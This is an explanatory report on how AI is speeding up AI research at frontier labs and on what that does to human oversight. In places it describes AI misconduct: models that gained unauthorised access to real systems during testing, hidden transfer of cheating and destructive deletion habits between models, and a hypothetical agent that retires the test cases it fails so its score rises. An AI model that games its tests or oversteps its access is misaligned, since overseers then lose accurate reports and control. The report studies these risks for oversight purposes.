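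The index also doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times. In practice, Claude also assists with tasks that people lead, so the company could have sped up considerably while the index was still near zero. The index is better suited to tracking how much work people have handed over to Claude. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But a rise over six months can fit many curves, including one that flattens once Claude has taken over the easier tasks.

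### METR's inspection of Anthropic

These measures all cover work inside the company. If AI were greatly speeding up that work, the models should also be improving faster. METR had an unusual opportunity to check this when its staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

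The inspectors saw scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and records of training compute and how efficiently the company used it. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The staff on the project disagreed, but most thought a doubling was likely. METR had considered such an acceleration unlikely beforehand, because diminishing returns and the need for more computing power would normally hold progress back. That makes it less likely that METR simply found what it expected.

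The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). The index puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so a model can receive a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Because the internal and public tests have few models in common, AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

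To detect an acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a break and one after it, and divide the second slope by the first to get an acceleration factor. METR estimated a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning that its models' scores rose almost twice as fast as before.

A slope estimated from a few recent models can change a lot with one score. If two models came out four months apart and one score were off by 2 points, the slope between them would be wrong by 6 points a year. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a range of 1.86 to 4.28 for Anthropic's estimates in April 2026, after Mythos Preview. By October, METR had more models to work with, including three unreleased ones.

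METR's confidence interval doesn't cover every source of error either. Different analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the acceleration was smaller than it appeared, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right. The evidence supports a real acceleration more strongly than any exact figure.

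### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

An acceleration could have causes other than AI, such as more chips, but chips could explain it only if compute had started to grow faster. If a company triples its training compute every year, the extra chips improve its models both before and after the break, so they can't explain why the second line is steeper. METR, which had access to the company's training compute figures, was confident that this acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Its published conclusion doesn't by itself rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments.

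METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, perhaps about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. The 80% applies to the increase in the rate of progress, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, which is about 38% of the current rate. Without AI's contribution, the rate would be 1.18, so AI would make progress about 1.6 times as fast.

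| Acceleration factor | Share of acceleration due to AI | Rate without that AI contribution | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.3 times |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 80% | 1.40 | 2.1 times |

These calculations assume that the causes add together. They also leave out any help AI gave during the earlier period, so the speed-up compared with having no AI could be larger. Even so, 1.6 is close to the 1.5 from applying Redwood Research's method to Kwa's estimate. This agreement is encouraging, but it isn't very strong evidence because both numbers depend on rough guesses.

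METR's interviewees said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. A company can therefore double its pace of research while people still direct the work.

METR also said that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that one such cause may have been large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed more than a year later, perhaps because it was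 then getting the same benefit.

This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. So a change in training methods had apparently produced a similar speedup before Anthropic's doubling.

A new training method could make the line steeper once and then leave it straight, whereas growing help from AI should keep making it steeper as the models improve. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen again recently, and adding the newest models raised the estimated acceleration. Both observations favour growing help from AI as the explanation, but only slightly, since the rise is well within the margin of error.

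The two causes may also have mattered at different times. Reinforcement learning could account for most of the extra progress in late 2025 and AI assistance for most of it in October 2026, with the first effect fading as the second grew. Two straight lines can't show such a change, because the second gives only one average rate for the whole year. METR may have seen evidence of it in the interviews and internal data, but readers can't check.

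### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

Anthropic had published several smaller estimates before METR's report. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview system card said the company was "well short" of a sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that the August Risk Report said AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to show further gains.

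That statement doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's 1.9. Anthropic was comparing its current pace with what its pace would be today without AI, while METR was comparing it with the company's past pace. If other causes also sped up progress, Anthropic's number will be smaller, as in the calculation above that reduces 1.9 to 1.6.

The private version of the August report was less reassuring, however. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The wording mattered more than usual because a factor of 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.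 KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The system cards for later models gave higher figures. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, which is compatible with 1.9. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October.

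Someone who followed only public releases would therefore have seen a smaller acceleration. But the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 doesn't prove that progress sped up further in those months, because METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report METR submitted, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement far more than was ideal.

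Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. This concern is reasonable, since a precise account of what made research faster would also show others how to do it. But the redactions leave the public without the evidence that could best separate AI's contribution from other causes.

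METR found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis supporting this conclusion. METR wasn't confident in it, because new information had changed its understanding of the possible bottlenecks several times.

METR listed reasons why its estimate of the acceleration might be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, because METR may have underestimated causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If Anthropic's models had gained 10 points a year in that period but would normally have gained 12, a current rate of 19 would be an acceleration by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

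The estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen recently and further automation could speed up research again. The index has also sometimes understated how much a new model changes what people can do in practice.

McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a different kind of measurement, Anthropic's pretraining loss over time. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and lower is better. OpenAI had released a similar curve the month before, going back to GPT-3.5. Because the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, it could help test nostalgebraist's explanation. If reinforcement learning alone made Anthropic's models improve faster, the benchmark scores should show a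 break in late 2025 and the loss curve should not.

A break in the loss curve still wouldn't show whether people or AI had found the improvements. OpenAI's published success rates for its agents show how often the agents finish the jobs researchers give them, but not how much sooner the next model arrives. The survey of managers that Cunningham and colleagues proposed would at least help by replacing the guessed exponents in these calculations with estimates from people who allocate both researchers and chips.

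## Why the difference matters for oversight

A company's research can speed up a great deal while people still direct it, as METR's interviewees described happening at Anthropic. Speed alone makes oversight harder, because people have less time for each change. Letting AI direct the research makes oversight harder in a different way, because the people in charge know less about a change when they start to check it.

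### What people lose as they direct less

Suppose an engineer wants a coding agent to delete fewer files by mistake and decides to penalise needless deletions during training. The engineer knows about the change, its purpose and its possible downsides, and the change won't happen if the engineer decides against it.

If an agent makes the decision instead, the engineer has to find the change in a log and work out the reason for it from the code and the agent's own account. Refusing the change also takes more effort, because it may go ahead unless somebody steps in.

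How easily people can reverse a change depends on what has come after it. If a team makes 10 changes a day and finds a flaw after 30 days, up to 300 later changes may rely on the flawed one. At 80 changes a day, the figure is 2,400. Restoring the old code also doesn't repair a model that the company has already trained with the flawed code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that the company would have to retrain the model and might never detect the flaw.

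People lose oversight in stages. If they set the goal and the test and leave the rest to agents, they no longer see most individual changes but can still reject a bad result. If agents also choose the test, people can still cancel the project, but they may have no independent evidence that they should.

### More changes than people can read

Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company hasn't said how much less closely people now read each change. The most detailed figures come from a business software company that doesn't build frontier models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the software company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged.

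The company reached the goal after ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

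The percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end, so the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers as a group wrote comments on more pull requests than before, about 65 compared with about 39, but still fell behind. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

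He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. For example, engineers later reversed about the same share of changes as before. But that measure misses slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what staff could spend on it, so the effects may be smaller elsewhere.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits* reports that in leading AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with no ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

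Frontier companies may face a larger shortfall in review time. If an engineer merges eight times as much code and reviewers have no more time, a reviewer who once covered 400 lines an hour has to cover 3,200.

Human-directed work also has too few reviewers, but people have at least chosen the goal and perhaps the test. When agents make those choices too, people have to rely much more on reading the changes, even though there are too many to read.

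### Flaws that pass from model to model

A change that nobody reviews can affect later models. Sarma and colleagues warn that anyone who compromised a research agent inside an AI company could subtly influence the systems that agent helps build. A careful reviewer might find this influence if it is in the training code, but reading the training data may not reveal it.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained another copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls far more often than it had before the training.

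A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose a teacher and a student each have one weight, w, that affects both numbers and animals. Each outputs the number 2w and gives owls a score of 3w, and both start with w at 1. Training the teacher to favor owls raises its w to 1.2, which also changes its number from 2 to 2.4. A student that learns to output 2.4 must raise its own w to 1.2, so its owl score rises from 3 to 3.6 even though it was trained only on the number.

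This works because the student and the teacher started with the same weights. In another model, the weights that affect numbers may have little to do with owls. Cloud and colleagues found that preferences passed between models adjusted from the same trained base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a different model family.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the basic result and extended it to politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. In another test, a simple classifier could barely tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. The effect was uneven, however. One of the three models they tested, Ministral, showed almost none,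 and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal.

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that reduces computation by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and usually weakened when the student model's standing instructions changed between training and testing.

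Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that explanation in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a fully trained student did so 3% of the time. But full training also passed on the preference with far more data. Companies train on much larger datasets, so the weak result at 25,800 examples is little reassurance. However, their data usually comes from many sources, which may dilute any one teacher's influence.

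The shared-base condition is also less strict than it first seemed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% did, typically by less than one point. A company therefore runs the greatest risk when it uses a model to write data for further training of the same base. A successor trained from scratch would probably pick up much less in this hidden way.

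Students can inherit a tendency to cheat as well as a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Students trained only on the numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it carry out safe tasks such as reading files. They used 25 search patterns to remove every record that mentioned deletion. Student models trained on the remaining records still chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks on average, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Results from the three training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, so the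 average is a poor predictor of any single student's behavior.

An AI auditor that read the records one at a time didn't prevent this either. The evidence may be spread across a whole dataset, with nothing suspicious in any single example. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that matched a teacher's lists only in how often each number appeared. In one model family, these still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that may help. It approximately recovers the teacher's hidden instruction from the data, even when the data doesn't change the student.

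Anthropic fears that rare misbehaviour could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". The experiments don't show this, because the students generally ended up with a weaker version of the trait. The chess teacher tried to cheat in every game. If each generation cheated at 58.3% of its teacher's rate, the fourth student would cheat in about 12% of games, close to the original model's starting rate. The habit would grow only if something favoured it, such as a benchmark on which cheating raised the score.

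People directed all of these experiments, so inheritance isn't caused by handing control to an AI. But handing over control does leave fewer chances for someone to interrupt inheritance. A person choosing training data might use a different teacher, whereas an agent might choose its own output because it is plentiful and easy to produce.

### Tests that the system can change

A good test can stop an inherited flaw by rejecting the models that have it, but not reliably if the system can change the test.

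Suppose an agent passes 160 of 200 test cases and may retire any case it considers out of date. In each round, it retires five of the cases it fails. After four rounds, it passes 160 of 180, or 89%. After eight, it passes all 160 that remain. The agent is no better than when it started, but anyone who sees only the score will see steady progress and have no reason to refuse the next update.

An agent can inflate its score without trying to cheat. Tests do contain errors, and AIDE² had a good reason to repair the scoring program that crashed. But an agent is more likely to investigate the cases it fails than the ones it passes, so it will mostly find errors that lower its score. Even if every case it removes is faulty, its score can end up too high, because the faulty cases it passes by luck stay in the test.

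A measure can also become less informative without anyone editing it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the target was the number of merged changes. A change counted the same whether it merged after a careful review, a silent approval or an automated check. The researchers point out that once review becomes lenient or automated, the standard for merging has itself changed.

Reviewing tests is therefore a good use of limited human attention. A team that can't read thousands of edits a week may still be able to read every proposed change to its tests. It can also keep one test that the agents can't alter and compare its score with the score on the test they can. In the example above, the score on the fixed test would have stayed at 80% while the other rose to 100%.

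### Who can answer for a change

When a change causes harm, the company needs someone who can explain the change, partly to find others with the same fault. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *Comprehension Audits*, says his colleagues are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. He barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, says staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another produced.

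We can't tell from two researchers' remarks how common this is, but some experimental evidence suggests that relying on AI reduces understanding. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average weren't significantly faster. The result may not apply to experts working on systems they already know.

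*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that whoever directed a piece of work and accepted its results should answer for all of it, however much of it AI did. A company following this rule would know whom to hold accountable, but that person might still understand very little of the work.

The proposed audits would test whether the people responsible for a contribution, such as a new training recipe, understand it. Independent auditors would choose the contribution and question those people, who couldn't use AI during the interview. As a group, the interviewees would need a thorough understanding of the design and of what the code does, and a good grasp of the results. They wouldn't have to explain the model's inner workings, which nobody in the industry understands well. If they failed, work on the contribution and any release that depended on it would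 stop until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its authority to release anything.

The prospect of an audit might encourage people to check more carefully. In a 1996 experiment, people who felt accountable for their decisions were less likely to accept an automated system's advice without checking it. But this depends on a person having directed the work. If an agent chose the goal, carried out the work and accepted the result, the auditors could question only the person who gave the agent permission.

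### The case that the difference matters little

Who directed a change may matter less than what the resulting model can do, how quickly it changes and how good the safeguards are. An agent that rewrites its own prompt inside a sealed test environment is modifying itself but may be harmless. A powerful model with internet access could do great damage even if people had chosen every detail of its training.

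Events in 2026 support this argument. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards and reached the internet because of a set-up mistake. People still led most of Anthropic's research at the time, yet the company acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encouraged such behaviour.

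Human review can also be worse than automated review. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website and found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they reached users, an improvement on the checks that had missed them. But the analysis covered only bugs that those checks had missed. It excluded any that people had caught and Claude would have missed, so it doesn't show which reviewer is better overall.

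Inattentive approval may be worse than none, because colleagues will assume someone has checked the change. A rule that required only a human signature could add delay without making anything safer. Handing more of the work to AI agents might even improve safety, since agents have already found methods that reduce several kinds of unwanted behaviour better than those researchers proposed.

These are strong objections to treating human direction as proof of safety or self-modification as proof of danger, but they are weaker reasons to ignore who directed a change. Safeguards sometimes fail, and people then have to find out why. Anthropic can remove a bad training environment only if its staff can work out what that environment rewarded, which would be harder if agents had written the environments, chosen which ones to use and judged the results. The objection about speed also partly supports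 the distinction, because people can study an agent's decisions afterwards when changes come slowly, but may only have time to make their own decisions in advance when changes come quickly.

### The training pauses of 2026

People at the leading companies could still stop some of this work in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model until it had better safeguards. The company made that decision itself and voluntarily told the US government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

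On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold while staff used smaller ones to check the models' behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Fortune (2026) reports that other research and product work continued. OpenAI said the new safeguards came at "great cost".

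Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause of several weeks, during which it stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it tests models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of the training had resumed by then, but according to OODA Loop, some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools.

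The pauses are good evidence that managers had the authority to stop training and would use it at some cost to their companies. They are much weaker evidence that people could have noticed a bad change in time. Both companies acted after their models had already caused trouble outside, and neither pause required a reviewer to understand and reject a particular change. People had also planned and started these runs, so the pauses didn't test whether anyone could stop a project that agents were directing. A pause in training also wouldn't stop an agent from editing its own scaffold.

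The two pauses also don't show that a company would stop when its rivals didn't. Both were partial and short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Anthropic says that a pause by one company mainly changes who is in the lead, and that a credible pause would need agreed conditions for starting and ending, and someone to judge whether companies had met them.

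## Where company policies and governments draw the line

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose when to pause in the summer of 2026, but they had also set some conditions in advance. Their safety policies, like Google DeepMind's, contain thresholds for AI research by AI that are supposed to trigger stronger safeguards when crossed. Governments have started to propose their own thresholds. Most of these thresholds depend on what a model can do or how fast progress is, and few depend on who directs the work.

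### What the company thresholds measure

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would have helped in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a better research scientist than any person, or if it speeds up research so much that, for several months in a row, a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as it did in 2024. OpenAI has to tighten its security when a model reaches High, and halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

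The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate thresholds for speed and autonomy. The company crosses the acceleration threshold if its use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. A model crosses the automation threshold if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Crossing either threshold calls for tighter security and a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind applies this to large-scale use inside the company as well as to public releases.

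Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a similar pair of thresholds. In 2025, the lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one was a "dramatic acceleration", roughly two years of progress in one year. The company's recent statements address the higher threshold and whether AI has doubled the pace of its research. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, weakened the consequences by dropping the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. The company now relies mainly on risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is low.

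All three companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who make the decision, and a board committee oversees them. An outside reviewer can disagree in public but can't make the decision. The companies can also revise a policy before a model reaches the thresholds it sets.

Because the thresholds measure different things, one laboratory could cross some and not others. These three laboratories are invented:

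| Laboratory | OpenAI's Critical level | Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold | Google DeepMind's automation threshold | Anthropic's doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People direct all research, and AI makes progress 2.2 times as fast | Not crossed | Probably crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Agents replace whole teams at the same cost and quality, but a shortage of chips holds the speed-up to 1.3 times | Not crossed | Unclear | Crossed | Not crossed |
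| New chips double the pace of progress, and AI contributes little | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The second laboratory has handed over far more control than the first, but only one threshold clearly reflects the difference. Amdahl's law explains why a threshold based on speed may not. If AI did 60% of the work six times as fast, research would take 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 of the time, so the pace would double while people still did 40% of the original work. A fivefold speed-up is possible only if people do less than a fifth of the original work. OpenAI's Critical level therefore implies a good deal of automation, much more than Anthropic's doubling does.

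### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) tested one of these thresholds against a company's private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

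After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have "already been crossed", as quoted by thezvi. She hadn't worked on the investigation, so this is her informed interpretation of the documents, not a second measurement.

Anthropic said in its public report in August that it was below a doubling. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company said it was only just below and that a higher figure was plausible.

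Both sides could be right about the numbers, because METR's estimate of 1.9 includes every cause of the acceleration, while Anthropic's policy applies only to the part that AI caused.

Better data would help, but probably not enough. The confidence interval around METR's estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, corresponds to a standard error of about 0.3. Distinguishing a true factor of 1.9 from a factor of 2 with 95% confidence would require a standard error of about 0.05, or six times the precision. No one is likely to achieve that with the handful of models a company trains each year.

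A policy with a numerical threshold therefore needs a rule for cases of doubt. Anthropic had reached the threshold, by its own private account, if a company must act once a doubling is plausible, but it fell just short if a company must act only once a doubling is the best estimate. The first rule is better for early warning because it triggers sooner. It would also produce more false alarms, and a company is less likely to accept it if each alarm is expensive.

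Anthropic hasn't conceded the point. In a 5 November statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised an analysis that would cover where the company stood against its policy. The pretraining-loss curve of 4 December isn't enough to determine that.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on legislation. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote that AI can't yet create the model that replaces it but might soon be able to. This addresses full autonomy, whereas METR and Cotra had asked about speed. A company can double its pace long before its models can work alone.

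### The British warning

The most direct government statement on the subject so far came from Britain on the same day. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK's science department, had written to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, and the government published the letter. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's directors as saying they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They add that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

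According to Inc. Russia's fuller summary, the directors think that using AI to develop AI could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027. They drew on three years of the institute's own research and on data that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations had shared. AI already plays a substantial part in more than 90% of research work at Anthropic, although the company has recorded no case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

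According to the new OpenAI figures, each researcher there manages agent work equivalent to nearly six eight-hour working days on an average day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who spent eight hours only checking that work would have about 80 minutes for each day's worth. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay in September, excluding pay in shares.

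Those numbers show how much work people have delegated, but not whether they still direct it. Six agents might be carrying out a plan that a researcher wrote that morning. The letter's argument applies either way, because it describes partial automation as dangerous too. If agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking, and mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

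The directors describe their conclusion as conjecture and don't know when or by how much development will speed up. They acknowledge that shortages of chips or training data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, and that many of their statistics are the companies' internal estimates. The institute does have some independent evidence of rapid progress. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February was doubling in under five. That finding measures capability in one field, and it would look the same whether people or AI had caused the improvement.

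AISI's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, defines recursive self-improvement as full automation, with no need for human intervention. It treats everything short of that as automation of AI research, which can be extensive even while people still set the priorities and judge the results. The primer also covers what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public keep track.

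Some of that evidence would have to come from inside the companies. They often use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so a regulator who tests only public models will often miss the most powerful ones. The institute plans to draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research and managing risk. These could at least get companies to report the same things in the same way. Anthropic's index, for instance, is hard to compare with OpenAI's count of working days.

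### A principle of human control

Burnham drew a simpler line. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he calls on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, which Britain leads in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
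- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first guardrail comes closest to addressing the difference between directing a change and merely being able to stop it. Oversight includes noticing a problem and stepping in, but people can do both without having chosen the goal or understood the method. A laboratory whose agents ran the whole research programme could claim to satisfy the guardrail, provided someone watched a monitor and had a stop button. Whether that counted as control would depend on how well the monitor worked and how quickly the person could act.

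The third guardrail could help enforce the first, because an independent expert could test the monitor and the button. But the compact has no agreed text yet, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

Burnham's government also plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under tougher security rules and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill could affect the data centres where AI companies train their models, but it doesn't address who directs the training.

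### Duties that reach inside the laboratories

The main national agreement in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor with good access could check a company's claims about automation, but the company could refuse to cooperate without breaking any law.

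California has gone further with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that has been in force since January 2026 and covers models that companies use only internally. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. The law doesn't require them to report how much of their research is led by AI.

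A company can also satisfy such a law with a document that has little to do with how it makes decisions. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the one it takes seriously. The essay also expresses doubt that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game.

Two bills in Congress would extend similar duties to the whole country. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe both in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to explain publicly how they use risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model internally. Developers would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

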